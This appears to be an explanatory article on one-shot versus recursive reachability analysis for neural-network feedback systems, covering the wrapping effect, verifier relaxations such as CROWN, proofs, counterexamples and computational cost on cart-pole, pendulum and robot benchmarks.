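# One-shot reachability analysis of neural network dynamical systems, by Shaoru Chen, Victor Preciado and Mahyar Fazlyab

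## What is computed, and why bounds grow from step to step

*One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, by Shaoru Chen, Victor Preciado and Mahyar Fazlyab, is a control engineering paper about computing guaranteed bounds on the future states of a system that contains a neural network, such as a robot with a learned controller. An engineer can compute these bounds one time step at a time, or combine several steps into one larger calculation and bound the outcome directly. Chen and colleagues ask when the combined calculation gives tighter bounds. They posted the paper in September 2022 and presented it in 2023 at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA).

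### Why bound the states at all

A learned controller runs in a loop: it takes the robot's current state as input and outputs a command, the command changes the state, and the new state is the controller's next input. An error at one step therefore affects every later step. Simulating the robot from many starting states is a good way to find failures, but it cannot prove that there are none. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) motivate their verification method in *OVERT* by pointing out that ordinary testing may miss a rare, catastrophic failure.

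Reachability analysis considers all the starting states together. Suppose the engineer knows only that the system starts somewhere in a given initial set. The reachable set at step t contains every state the system could be in at that step. If this set does not overlap the unsafe region (the space a wall occupies, say), the system is safe at step t wherever in the initial set it started.

Computing exact reachable sets is NP-hard for systems with a neural network in the loop, as Rober and How (2024) note in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Engineers instead compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and usually contains other states too.

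This means the test can prove that the system is safe, but not that it is unsafe. The reachable set lies inside the over-approximation, so the system is safe if the over-approximation misses the unsafe region. If the two overlap, the test is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only unreachable states that the simpler shape added. Proving that the system is unsafe requires an actual trajectory that ends in the unsafe region.

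False alarms of this kind occur in practice. Rober and How bounded a simple two-state system under a neural controller one step at a time, and at the fifth step their bounding set crossed a safety limit. When they recomputed that set directly from the initial set, it stayed clear of the limit, which showed that the system was safe at that step. Whether an engineer can prove a safe system safe therefore depends largely on how tight the bound is, meaning how little it adds to the true set.

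### The system, the template and the verifier

Chen and colleagues study systems of the form

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, w_t)

where x_t is the state at step t, a list of n numbers, and w_t is a disturbance about which the engineer knows only that it lies in a bounded set W. The function f contains one or more neural networks, and this is what makes the system a neural network dynamical system.

One of the paper's test cases is a cart with a pole balanced on it. The state has four entries: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular speed. One neural network computes the control input from the state. The next state is the sum of a linear model's prediction, the output of a second network trained to supply what the linear model leaves out, and a disturbance of at most 0.05 in each entry. The function f combines all of these steps.

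When a network has learned the physics from data, as in this cart-pole example, a proof about f applies to the model and does not automatically carry over to the real machine. Sidrane and colleagues criticise earlier work with approximate models for this reason. To extend the proof to the real machine, the engineer would need a bound on the modelling error, which could then be included in w_t.

Write X_0 for the initial set. The exact reachable sets follow from

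R_0 = X_0, and R_{t+1} = { f(x, w) : x in R_t, w in W }.

Even when X_0 is a box, R_1 can have bent edges, and the reachable set tends to get more complicated with each step. The engineer therefore chooses a family of simple shapes in advance, called the template, and looks for a member of that family that contains the reachable set. The simplest template is the box, which gives each entry of the state a lower and an upper limit, so a box for the four-entry cart-pole state needs eight numbers. More generally, the template can be a polytope, a flat-sided body, whose face directions c_1, …, c_N the engineer chooses beforehand. The engineer then determines how far out the face with direction c_i must sit by finding an upper bound on c_i · x over all states x in the reachable set.

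A verifier computes these numbers. This is an algorithm that takes a network and a bounded set of inputs and returns bounds on the network's output that hold for every input in the set. Chen and colleagues call it a "propagator". Some verifiers find the exact position of each face. Others replace the network's nonlinear parts with something easier to handle, which is faster but gives looser bounds. Below, V(g, Z) is the template set that the verifier returns for a network g with inputs in Z.

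### Two routes to step t

Recursive analysis applies the verifier to a single step, again and again:

B_0 = X_0, and B_{t+1} = V(f, B_t × W).

The bounding set for one step is the input set for the next. The result is sound by induction, because if B_t contains every reachable state at step t, then B_{t+1} contains every state that f maps them to. The network under analysis stays the same size at every step.

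One-shot analysis starts from the unrolled network, a chain of t copies of f with the output of each copy feeding the next. For two steps this is

f^(2)(x_0, w_0, w_1) = f( f(x_0, w_0), w_1 )

and so on up to f^(t). The bounding set for step t is then

S_t = V( f^(t), X_0 × W × … × W ), with t copies of W.

The disturbance needs its own input at every step because its value may change from step to step. In the cart-pole example, the three-step network has 16 inputs, four for the initial state and four for each of the three disturbances. To bound several steps, the engineer runs the verifier on f^(1), f^(2) and f^(3) in turn, starting each time from X_0 rather than from the bounding set for an earlier step, and the networks grow with the number of steps.

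The superscript here counts copies of f, but in *NN-System-Reachability*, the code page for the paper, Chen writes f^(t) for the map that yields x_{t+1}, which contains t + 1 copies. The names of the two approaches also vary. Sidrane and colleagues call the step-by-step approach "concrete" and the joint one "symbolic", as do Rober and How.

Recursive and one-shot analysis would give identical sets if the verifier could return exact images, with no template and no relaxation. Any difference between them comes from approximation and where it happens. Recursive analysis keeps only a template-shaped bound on x_t before the next step begins.

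### A square that turns

In an example that is not from the paper, a system in the plane with no disturbance rotates the state by 45 degrees about the origin at each step, and the initial set is the box [−1, 1]². A network with one linear layer computes this rotation exactly, and a verifier can find the smallest box around its output without error, so any looseness in the bounds must come from using boxes.

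After one step the square stands on one corner. The corner (1, 1) has moved to (0, √2), and the smallest box around the tilted square is [−√2, √2]². Both routes give this box at step 1.

The two analyses give different boxes at step 2. Recursive analysis starts from the box [−√2, √2]², which includes the corner (√2, √2). This corner is unreachable, because it lies at distance 2 from the origin and no true state is ever further away than √2. The next turn carries it to (0, 2), so the new box has half-width 2. One-shot analysis treats the two turns together as a quarter turn, which maps the original square onto itself, so its box has half-width 1.

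| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width, recursive | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 | 5.66 | 8 | 11.31 | 16 |
| Half-width, one-shot | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

At step t, the recursive box has half-width (√2)^t. After eight steps the square is back where it began, with area 4, but the recursive box around it has area 1,024. Suppose states with first coordinate 2 or more are unsafe. The one-shot boxes prove safety at every step, while the recursive box touches the unsafe region at step 2 and cannot prove safety from then on.

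This growth of error from repeatedly wrapping bounding sets around earlier ones is called the wrapping effect, and it was known long before neural network verification. *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic* (Rump and Kashiwagi) gives a square turned by 45 degrees as the simplest example. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) follows a version due to Moore through a full revolution, in which a box of width 0.1 grows to 1.6 after eight 45-degree turns, the same factor of 16.

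In a linear system, each step multiplies the state by a matrix A. Let |A| be the same matrix with all minus signs removed. If a box centred on the origin has half-widths r (one for each coordinate), the smallest box around its image has half-widths |A| r. After t steps, the recursive half-widths are therefore |A|^t r, and the one-shot half-widths are |A^t| r. The recursive box is never smaller than the one-shot box and may be far larger, because positive and negative terms can cancel in A^t but not in |A|^t. For the 45-degree turn, every entry of |A| is 1/√2, and each recursive step multiplies the half-widths by √2.

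The boxes can keep growing even when the true set settles. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, starts with a signal filter in which each output is 1.8 times the previous one, minus 0.9 times the one before that, plus a small input term. In simulation the output settles around 14. But subtracting intervals adds their widths, so the interval width at each step is 1.8 times the previous width *plus* 0.9 times the one before that. The width grows from 0.1 at step 1 to about 117 at step 10 and about 10^33 at step 100. One remedy Revol tests is to compute only every k-th output, with k large enough that the k-step matrix still shrinks boxes when its entries are replaced by their absolute values. This applies the idea of joining steps to a linear system, and for the turning square k = 2 is enough.

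Joining steps also takes more computation in the linear case. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) distinguishes between methods that propagate each set from the previous one and methods that start again from the initial set. It notes that the second kind avoids the wrapping effect but is less computationally efficient.

### From turning squares to neural networks

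Chen and colleagues call this growth over time "compounding errors". They use "concretization errors" for the loss each time a shape with finitely many flat faces replaces the true set of values at an intermediate point. To concretize is to replace what is known about an intermediate state with an explicit bounding set. All the error in the turning square is concretization error.

Nonlinear networks add a further error, because most verifiers that run in a practical amount of time only approximate the network's activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions between its layers. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A verifier may enclose the ReLU's bent graph between straight lines, and the enclosure is usually looser when the range of possible inputs is wider. An inflated box at one step can therefore make the verifier less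 accurate at the next, in addition to the error from wrapping.

One-shot analysis removes the intermediate boxes between steps, but it still approximates the activation functions, and the verifier must carry the resulting errors through t times as many layers. Joining steps can therefore loosen the bounds for neural networks, depending on the verifier, although it never does in the linear case. Chen calls it surprising that the one-shot bounds are not always tighter, given that the verifier analyzes the larger computation as a whole.

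Chen and colleagues prove that one-shot bounds are never looser than recursive ones for a specified class of verifiers, and they give an example of a verifier outside that class for which one-shot bounds are looser. They attribute the difference between the two methods to concretization error, and run numerical examples, mainly on the cart-pole system.

One-shot analysis predates the paper by Chen and colleagues, which credits Sidrane and colleagues and Karg and Lucia as earlier users. In *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020), Karg and Lucia took a linear system with a ReLU controller and wrote k copies of the closed loop into a single mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Here those variables record whether each ReLU is on or off at each step. Solving the program once for every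 face of the chosen polytope gives the exact position of that face after k steps. The paper also lists recursive methods, among them Reach-SDP, which uses semidefinite programming. Chen and colleagues study what happens when an engineer runs an existing verifier on the unrolled network instead of on one step at a time, and they propose no new solver.

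## Choosing the verifier: when the one-shot bound is guaranteed to be tighter

Whether analyzing several time steps together tightens the bounds depends on how the verifier approximates each nonlinear unit and what information it passes from one layer to the next.

### One optimisation problem, three treatments of a ReLU

Many verifiers solve, directly or in effect, an optimisation problem with a variable for every intermediate value in the network. Write z_k for the output of layer k and z_L for the output of the whole network. To place the face with direction c, the verifier solves

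maximise c · z_L
subject to (input of layer k, z_k) in C_k for every layer k, with the network's inputs in their given sets.

Here C_k is the set of input-output pairs that the verifier allows for layer k. It must contain every pair the layer can produce, so that the computed maximum is never below the true one. For a linear layer, C_k can be exact, and the verifiers differ mainly in how they handle the activation functions.

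Take a single ReLU with input v and output y, and suppose the verifier already knows that v lies in [ℓ, u]. If ℓ ≥ 0 then y = v, and if u ≤ 0 then y = 0, so neither case needs an approximation. If ℓ < 0 < u the unit is undecided. Chen and colleagues list three treatments of an undecided unit:

- **Exact (mixed-integer).** y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ v − (1 − μ)ℓ and y ≤ μu, where μ is 0 or 1. Setting μ = 1 forces y = v, and μ = 0 forces y = 0.
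- **Triangle.** y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y ≤ u(v − ℓ)/(u − ℓ). The last line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the three together enclose the smallest convex region around it.
- **Two lines.** The same upper line, and a single lower line y ≥ αv with a slope α between 0 and 1.

On the interval [−1, 1], for example, the triangle allows any y from 0 to 0.5 when v = 0, but the true value is 0. With two lines and α = 1, the verifier also allows y = −1 when v = −1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

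The looser treatments take much less computation. Exact verification may have to search through on-off combinations of the undecided units, while the triangle requires solving a linear program and two lines need no solver. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compared the resulting bounds on image classifiers. For one ordinarily trained network with two hidden layers, the upper bound on the share of test images that a small perturbation could make the network misclassify was 49% with a mixed-integer solver stopped after an hour per problem, 66% with the triangle and 76% with a fast two-line method. Theorem 1 below compares one-shot and recursive analysis using the same verifier, so it does not imply that one-shot analysis with two lines gives a tighter bound than recursive analysis with an exact solver.

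### Which verifiers are separable

Chen and colleagues call a verifier separable if it is equivalent to a problem of this form in which the constraints for different layers share no auxiliary variables. Neighbouring layers still share z_k, which is the output of one and the input of the next. But the variable μ for one ReLU appears in no other layer's constraints, and no constraint links non-adjacent layers.

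Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab count three groups of methods as separable. The first is complete verifiers for ReLU networks, which always find the exact answer given enough time and are equivalent to the mixed-integer problem. The second is linear programming verifiers, which qualify directly. Methods that solve the dual of the linear program also belong to this group, because the two problems have the same optimal value. The third is backward linear bound propagation, the usual method when each activation function is bounded by one line above and one below.

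Backward propagation starts from c · z_L and rewrites it in terms of earlier and earlier layers. For an upper bound, it replaces y at each ReLU by its upper line if the coefficient of y is positive and by its lower line if the coefficient is negative. Once only the network's inputs remain, simple arithmetic gives the maximum over a box. If the two lines are the only constraints on each ReLU, this substitution gives the exact optimum of the linear program. Salman and colleagues describe it as a greedy bound because their version of the program also requires each v to stay within [ℓ, u], which the substitution ignores.

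The list does not include semidefinite verifiers or forward linear bound propagation. Chen and colleagues could not identify an equivalent separable problem for the latter.

### Why the one-shot bound is never looser

Lemma 1 of the paper compares one-shot and recursive analysis when the recursive analysis concretizes a single intermediate value. In the two-step case, this value is x_1. We write c_1, …, c_N for the face directions and leave out disturbances for now.

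1. Recursive analysis first finds h_j, the largest value of c_j · x_1 that the constraints of step 1 allow, for each j. This gives B_1, the set of all x with c_j · x ≤ h_j for every j. It then maximises c_i · x_2 over the constraints of step 2, with x_1 anywhere in B_1.

2. These calculations can be written as one problem. A point x_1 lies in B_1 exactly when, for each j, some assignment of values to step 1 meets the constraints of that step and ends in a state x_1^j with c_j · x_1 ≤ c_j · x_1^j. The combined problem therefore has one set of variables for step 2 and N duplicate sets for step 1, and only these N inequalities connect them.

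3. Now take any assignment that the one-shot problem allows. Copy its step-1 values into all N duplicates, and its step-2 values into the variables for step 2. Each connecting inequality becomes c_j · x_1 ≤ c_j · x_1, which is true. The combined problem therefore allows the copy, and c_i · x_2 has not changed.

4. The recursive maximum is thus taken over every value the one-shot problem can reach, and possibly others. It cannot be smaller. Every face of the one-shot set lies at or inside the corresponding recursive face, so S_2 is contained in B_2.

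Theorem 1 extends this to any number of steps. Suppose S_{t−1} is contained in B_{t−1}, and take any assignment that the one-shot problem allows for t steps. Its state at step t − 1 lies in S_{t−1} and therefore in B_{t−1}, so its last step is also allowed in the recursive problem. Hence S_t is contained in B_t. The argument also holds with disturbances, because each w_t is another input with its own set W. The paper describes the one-shot bound as "tighter", but the proof establishes only that it is at least as tight, and the two sets can be equal.

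The two bounds are equal when the template loses nothing, meaning that B_1 contains only states that the constraints of step 1 allow. Every x_1 in B_1 then has a valid assignment for step 1, which can be combined with any valid assignment for step 2 that starts from the same x_1. The result is a one-shot solution, because a separable verifier has no other constraint linking the two steps that could rule it out. The gap between the bounds therefore comes entirely from concretization, as Chen and colleagues say. For instance, with one state variable, an exact verifier and no disturbance, joining steps does not tighten the bound when X_0 is an interval, since a continuous function maps an interval to an interval.

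### The counterexample with forward propagation

Chen and colleagues trained a ReLU network to imitate a Rayleigh-Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables, and bounded the network's states with boxes, without any disturbance. The one-shot boxes were tighter than the recursive ones with backward propagation, but looser with forward propagation over two steps, where the code page describes them as "much more conservative". The paper plots the boxes but does not report their widths.

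Both methods came from auto_LiRPA, a software library that Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. Forward propagation works from the input towards the output and stores one upper and one lower line for every unit, in terms of the network's inputs. To get the upper line of a weighted sum, it multiplies the positive weights by the upper lines of the terms and the negative weights by their lower lines.

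This rule can go wrong when the same quantity appears twice. A one-dimensional example, which is not in the paper, is enough to show it:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x), starting from X_0 = [−1, 1].

In step 1, x_0 + 2 is always positive, so the first ReLU returns x_0 + 2. The second is undecided. Take y ≥ x_0 as its lower line; its upper line is y ≤ (x_0 + 1)/2. Subtracting gives

(x_0 + 3)/2 ≤ x_1 ≤ 2,

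so x_1 lies in [1, 2], which is also the true range.

In step 2 both ReLUs have positive inputs, so x_2 = (x_1 + 2) − x_1 = 2. Recursive analysis gives exactly 2 with either kind of propagation, because it treats x_1 as a new input whose upper and lower lines are both x_1 itself, so the two x_1 terms cancel. One-shot backward propagation also gives exactly 2, because it adds the coefficients of x_1, 1 and −1, before substituting anything for x_1.

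One-shot forward propagation has already replaced x_1 by two different lines in x_0. For the upper bound on x_2 it takes the upper line of x_1 + 2, which is 4, and subtracts the lower line of x_1, which is (x_0 + 3)/2. At x_0 = −1 the result is 3. In effect the calculation uses a high value of x_1 in one term and a low value in the other, though both terms contain the same number. The lower bound comes out as 1 in the same way. In later steps the error doubles each time:

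| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [1, 2] | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recursive, forward or backward | [1, 2] | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One-shot, backward | [1, 2] | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One-shot, forward | [1, 2] | [1, 3] | [0, 4] | [−2, 6] |

Concretization helps here because replacing x_1 by the interval [1, 2] restores the fact that x_1 is a single number, although it loses the connection between x_1 and x_0. Whether this tightens the bound overall depends on the system. For the turning square, one-shot forward propagation is exact, since each unit's upper and lower lines coincide in a linear network. An engineer who uses forward propagation therefore has no guarantee that either the one-shot or the recursive bound will be tighter. The paper does not trace the cause of the oscillator result, but lost cancellation of this kind is a plausible explanation.

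The same loss occurs inside a single network. Xu and colleagues work through an example with two hidden layers. Interval arithmetic bounds the network's output within [−56, 32], and forward propagation tightens this to [−56, 24.29]. Backward propagation, using the same lines for each ReLU, gives [−42, 24.29].

### Does the proof survive when the ReLU constraints change?

The proof of Lemma 1 uses the same constraint sets C_k for recursive and one-shot analysis. But the constraints for an undecided ReLU depend on the bounds ℓ and u, which the verifier must also compute in practice. In their linear programming experiment, Chen and colleagues compute these bounds inductively, layer by layer. Recursive analysis then derives the intervals inside step 2 from B_1, while one-shot analysis derives them from X_0 through all of step 1. The intervals will usually differ, and so will the constraints.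 Chen and colleagues do not discuss this, and the check that follows is not taken from their paper.

The difference is harmless for the exact treatment, since any valid ℓ and u describe the same ReLU. The triangle is also safe, because if one interval lies inside another, its triangle lies inside the other's triangle. Working forward through the layers shows that the one-shot intervals are never wider than the recursive ones, so every one-shot solution meets the recursive constraints and the copying argument holds. The argument also holds for two lines with a slope α fixed in advance, such as the variants with slope always 0 or always 1 in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023). In both cases the verifier must compute ℓ and u with the same method that it uses for the final bound.

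The argument fails when the slope depends on the interval. CROWN, the backward method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) presented in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, sets the lower line's slope α to 1 if u ≥ |ℓ| and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, and it works well on average. CROWN certified perturbations up to 26% larger than an earlier method that gave both lines the same slope. But a smaller interval can produce a worse bound. On [−3, 2], the slope is 0 and the lower bound on y is 0. On [−1, 2], which lies inside that interval, the slope is 1 and the lower bound drops to −1.

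This can make a one-shot bound looser than the recursive one. Take a state (p, q) and the system

f(p, q) = ( ReLU(p − q − 1), p ),

starting with p in [−3, 6] and q = −1.

In step 1 the ReLU's input is p_0 itself, in [−3, 6], so CROWN picks slope 1. Its box for the state after step 1 is [−3, 6] in both entries. The routes then separate:

- **Recursive.** From that box, the ReLU's input in step 2 lies in [−10, 8]. CROWN picks slope 0, and the first entry of the state lies in [0, 8].
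- **One-shot.** The method knows how the two entries depend on p_0, so it narrows the ReLU's input to [−1, 2]. CROWN now picks slope 1, and the first entry lies in [−1, 2].

The true range is [0, 2]. The one-shot interval is much narrower than the recursive one but extends below it, so S_2 is not contained in B_2. Chen and colleagues describe α as a parameter the user chooses and include CROWN among the separable methods. Their theorem holds for backward propagation if the user fixes the slopes beforehand, but it can fail when CROWN's own rule sets them.

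It is unclear how often this matters in practice. In the published plots for backward propagation, the one-shot boxes are tighter, and in the example above the loss is small next to the gain. An easy remedy is to intersect the two sets. Both are guaranteed to contain the reachable set, so their intersection also contains it. In the example, the intersection is exactly [0, 2].

The guarantee can also fail in auto_LiRPA's hybrid mode, which saves computation by getting every intermediate ℓ and u from interval arithmetic and using backward propagation only for the final output. In one-shot analysis, the interval arithmetic runs through all the steps without a restart. For f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x), it places x_2 in [−1, 5], although the true value is 2. A ReLU that is active in step 3 is then treated as undecided, and with slope 1 the one-shot bound on x_3 is [1.5, 2]. Recursive analysis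 in the same mode still gives exactly 2. Engineers who want the guarantee should therefore check how the tool computes its intermediate intervals, as well as whether the final pass runs backward.

### What current verifiers offer

The most successful descendant of CROWN is alpha-beta-CROWN, which placed first among the seven ranked tools in the 2025 neural network verification competition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It can search for good slopes by gradient ascent instead of using CROWN's rule for α. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that only the slope of the lower line can vary, while the upper line is fixed. By linear programming duality, the best slopes give the same bound as the triangle for the same intervals. The guarantee holds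 for the triangle, but gradient ascent may stop before it reaches the best slopes, so the guarantee does not automatically carry over to the slopes it finds.

The tool can also optimise the intermediate intervals together with the final bound. According to the team's entry in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), this can beat an ordinary linear programming verifier. The proof doesn't cover this mode, because the constraints are no longer fixed before the optimisation begins. It also doesn't cover cutting planes, which are additional constraints that can link units in different layers.

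Branch and bound can restore the guarantee. The verifier splits the problem into smaller ones, either by dividing the input box or by fixing undecided ReLUs as on or off, and bounds each one. For a ReLU network, a complete search gives the exact position of each face, so Theorem 1 applies. A search that reaches its time limit returns a valid but looser bound, and searches on the larger unrolled network are more likely to reach the limit.

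Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show control engineers how to use the verifier for recursive analysis. One-shot analysis needs no new algorithm, because the verifier accepts any function built from its supported operations, and the user can write the t-step function f^(t) as an ordinary PyTorch loop. Li and colleagues note that the verifier supports only boxes as input domains. In recursive analysis with a polytope template, the engineer must therefore enclose each bounding set in a box before the next step, which adds another concretization. One-shot analysis avoids this if X_0 and W are boxes.

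## Choosing how many steps to join: cost, memory and measured results

One-shot analysis is slower than recursive analysis because the network it analyzes grows with each time step. At step t, that network contains t copies of f, while recursive analysis uses one copy at every step. Bounding every step up to a horizon T therefore takes T(T + 1)/2 copies in total, compared with T for recursive analysis. For eight steps, that is 36 copies instead of 8, and for thirty steps, 465 instead of 30.

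Running time usually grows faster than the number of copies. CROWN, for example, makes a separate backward pass for every layer whose input ranges it needs, so its running time rises roughly with the square of the depth. Mixed-integer solvers can take much longer in the worst case, which Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, put at about 2^(tm) for t joined steps with m variables each, though typical problems are far easier. Memory use also grows, because the verifier must store the constraints or linear bounds for all t copies at once.

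Chen and colleagues give one piece of practical advice: treat the number of joined steps as a setting that trades tightness against cost, and make it as large as time and memory allow. They do not discuss scaling any further. If the horizon is too long to join in one piece, the engineer has to start from a bounding set part of the way along:

B_t = V( f^(k), B_{t−k} × W × … × W ), with k copies of W.

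Setting k = 1 gives recursive analysis, and k = t gives one-shot analysis. For values in between, the analysis periodically restarts from an explicit bounding set, and each restart adds another concretization. The advice covers how large k should be but not where to place the restarts, which also matters a good deal.

### The cart-pole experiments

Chen and colleagues timed both approaches on two models of the cart and pole, using an Intel Core i7-6700K desktop processor. In the first, a single ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units imitates the whole closed loop, cart and controller together, in steps of 0.05 seconds. There is no disturbance. The initial set is a box:

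- position between 2.0 and 2.2 m
- velocity between 1.0 and 1.2 m/s
- pole angle between −0.174 and −0.104 radians (about −10 to −6 degrees)
- angular speed between −1.0 and −0.8 radians per second

The verifier used the triangle relaxation and solved the resulting linear programs with the commercial solver Gurobi. The recursive boxes became too loose to be useful within 8 steps, or 0.4 seconds of motion. The one-shot boxes stayed informative for all 30 steps that Chen and colleagues computed, or 1.5 seconds. For the first 8 steps, one-shot analysis took 161.3 seconds of solver time, 52 times the 3.1 seconds that recursive analysis took. The one-shot runs contain only 4.5 times as many copies of the network, so the solver time per copy was more than eleven times as long. The paper gives no time for the full 30 steps.

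The second model is the disturbed one described earlier. Its controller has 100 hidden ReLU units, and the network that corrects the linear model has 50 hidden tanh units. The cart starts between 0 and 0.3 m with a velocity between −0.2 and −0.1 m/s, and the pole starts between 0.262 and 0.312 radians with an angular velocity between −0.15 and −0.05 rad/s. Chen and colleagues used backward linear bound propagation, which can handle tanh. Over 3 steps, the one-shot method gave tighter boxes than the recursive method but took 2.22 seconds instead of 1.01. Beyond 3 steps, both methods' bounds were too loose to plot usefully.

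Chen and colleagues attribute the short horizon to backward propagation, which solves a weaker relaxation than the linear program. That is probably part of the reason, but the two experiments also use different networks, initial sets and disturbances. In the second model, the disturbance of ±0.05 alone can spread the pole's angle across a range of 0.1 radians in a single step, twice the width of its initial interval, so some of the growth is in the reachable set itself. The two results therefore do not show how many steps would be gained by switching from backward propagation to linear programming on the same system.

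The paper also doesn't quantify how much tighter the boxes become with the extra time, since it shows them only in plots, without widths or volumes. It reports no repeated trials, and neither model has more than four state variables or 200 hidden units per step.

### A longer test by another group

Rober and How ran one-shot analysis as a baseline, citing Chen and colleagues for the method. They used the same model of processor with 32 GB of memory and computed bounds with CROWN in auto_LiRPA. Their first problem was the two-state system described earlier, a double integrator in which the controller sets the acceleration of a point moving along a line. The controller has three hidden layers of 30, 20 and 10 units. One-shot analysis verified all 30 steps in 29.42 seconds.

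In the second problem, a slightly larger network steers a ground robot past two circular obstacles at constant speed. The robot has three state variables, two for position and one for heading, but the horizon is 52 steps and the motion is nonlinear. One-shot analysis ran out of memory after 40 sets and 390 seconds. Rober and How estimate that the whole horizon would have taken 864 seconds on a machine with enough memory. By that estimate, 1.3 times as many sets take 2.2 times as long. This growth is roughly cubic, which is consistent with the time per set rising with the square of the number of steps.

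The 40 sets were as tight as those from a rival method that does verify the robot. That method splits the initial set into small boxes, where the relaxations are tighter, and runs recursive analysis on each. The robot needed 6 × 6 × 18 boxes, and so 33,696 single-step calculations, which took 540 seconds and all 32 GB of memory. Splitting also requires much more computation with each additional state variable, whereas the computation for one-shot analysis depends mainly on network size and the number of steps.

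### Schedules that mix long and short steps

Sidrane and colleagues had already run into this computational burden with OVERT, which uses mixed-integer programming. Each joined step adds about the same number of constraints, and they expected joining every step to severely limit the horizon. The user therefore schedules the joint bounds by hand. For a pendulum over 25 steps, Sidrane's team computed joint bounds at steps 10, 20 and 25, each starting from the previous joint bound, and used single steps in between. OVERT needs the single-step sets anyway, because it replaces functions such as the sine with piecewise linear bounds, and constructing these bounds requires the range of the state at each step.

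The aim was to prove that the pendulum's angle never falls below −0.2167 radians. With a controller of two 50-unit layers, analyzing one step at a time took under 4 minutes, but the bounds were too loose to prove this. The mixed schedule proved it in just under 12 minutes. That schedule contains 47 copies of the one-step system, while a full one-shot analysis would contain 325, including 25 in a single program.

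The gain was smaller on other systems. For a cruise controller over 55 steps, the joint sets were only modestly tighter, which Sidrane and colleagues attribute to the system itself. For TORA, a cart stabilised by a rotating weight, they had to restart every 5 steps to keep the programs manageable. Even so, 15 steps took more than 18 hours with a controller of three 100-unit layers.

Most of that time went into finding the exact limits of each box. When Sidrane and colleagues had the solver check only whether any trajectory could reach an unsafe state, the same TORA problem took less than 9 minutes, with all the steps joined and no restarts. They recommend this yes-or-no form whenever the engineer doesn't need the sets. But every new safety question requires a new run, while a computed set can be used to answer many.

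The TTT algorithm of Sidrane and Tumova replaces the hand-set schedule with a time budget. It starts by running one-shot analysis from the initial set over 1 step, then 2, then 3, and so on. After each run, it estimates the time per joined step and checks whether the remaining budget would cover the rest of the horizon at that rate. When the budget would fall short, the algorithm covers the remaining steps in jumps of about the length it has reached, evened out to avoid a short last jump. For example, if the search stops at step 10 of 25, the algorithm covers the other 15 steps in jumps of 8 and 7.

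Sidrane and Tumova compared TTT with OVERT's own schedules and found that TTT reached similar error in 20–70% less time. Their results for a car over 10 steps also include volumes, which the cart-pole experiments lack. The error below is the total volume of the computed boxes divided by that of the boxes around a million simulated trajectories, so 1 would be ideal.

| Method | Error, 100-unit controller | Time | Error, 200-unit controller | Time |
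|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 37.7 | 10.3 s | 37.9 | 11.1 s |
| OVERT's schedule | 4.90 | 400 s | 5.29 | 378 s |
| TTT | 3.89 | 117 s | 4.43 | 131 s |

Joining steps cut the volume by a factor of eight to ten here but took about twelve times as much computing time. TTT probably does better than the fixed schedule because it computes its early sets directly from the initial set, and early errors have the most time to grow. A bigger time budget does not guarantee tighter sets, and the algorithm can overrun its budget because it assumes that computing time grows in proportion to the number of joined steps.

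### Why longer intervals failed on the robot

Rober and How also tried a fixed schedule on the robot, with a joint calculation every k steps and single steps in between. The schedule failed at k = 6 and 7, succeeded at 8, and failed at every larger value they tested, up to 24. With k = 8, it also failed when they increased the obstacles' radii, originally 2.2 and 1.6, by just 0.002.

The failures at 6 and 7 occur because frequent restarts let the wrapping effect build up. Rober and How do not trace the failures above 8 in detail, but the schedule may be the cause, since longer intervals leave more single steps between joint calculations. With k = 10, the sets at steps 41 to 49 come from single steps and get looser until the joint calculation at step 50. If the robot passes an obstacle late in this stretch, the loose set overlaps the obstacle, and a tight set a few steps later does not remove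 that overlap.

The turning square from earlier shows the same thing. The table gives the half-width of the box under three fixed schedules.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| k = 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |
| k = 4 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 1 |

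If states with first coordinate 2 or more are unsafe, the analysis proves safety at every step with k = 2, but with k = 4 it cannot prove safety at steps 2, 3, 6 and 7, which are all in the gaps. The engineer could fix this by also computing the sets in the gaps jointly, each from the last restart. For k = 10, this raises the number of copies in each block from 19 to 55.

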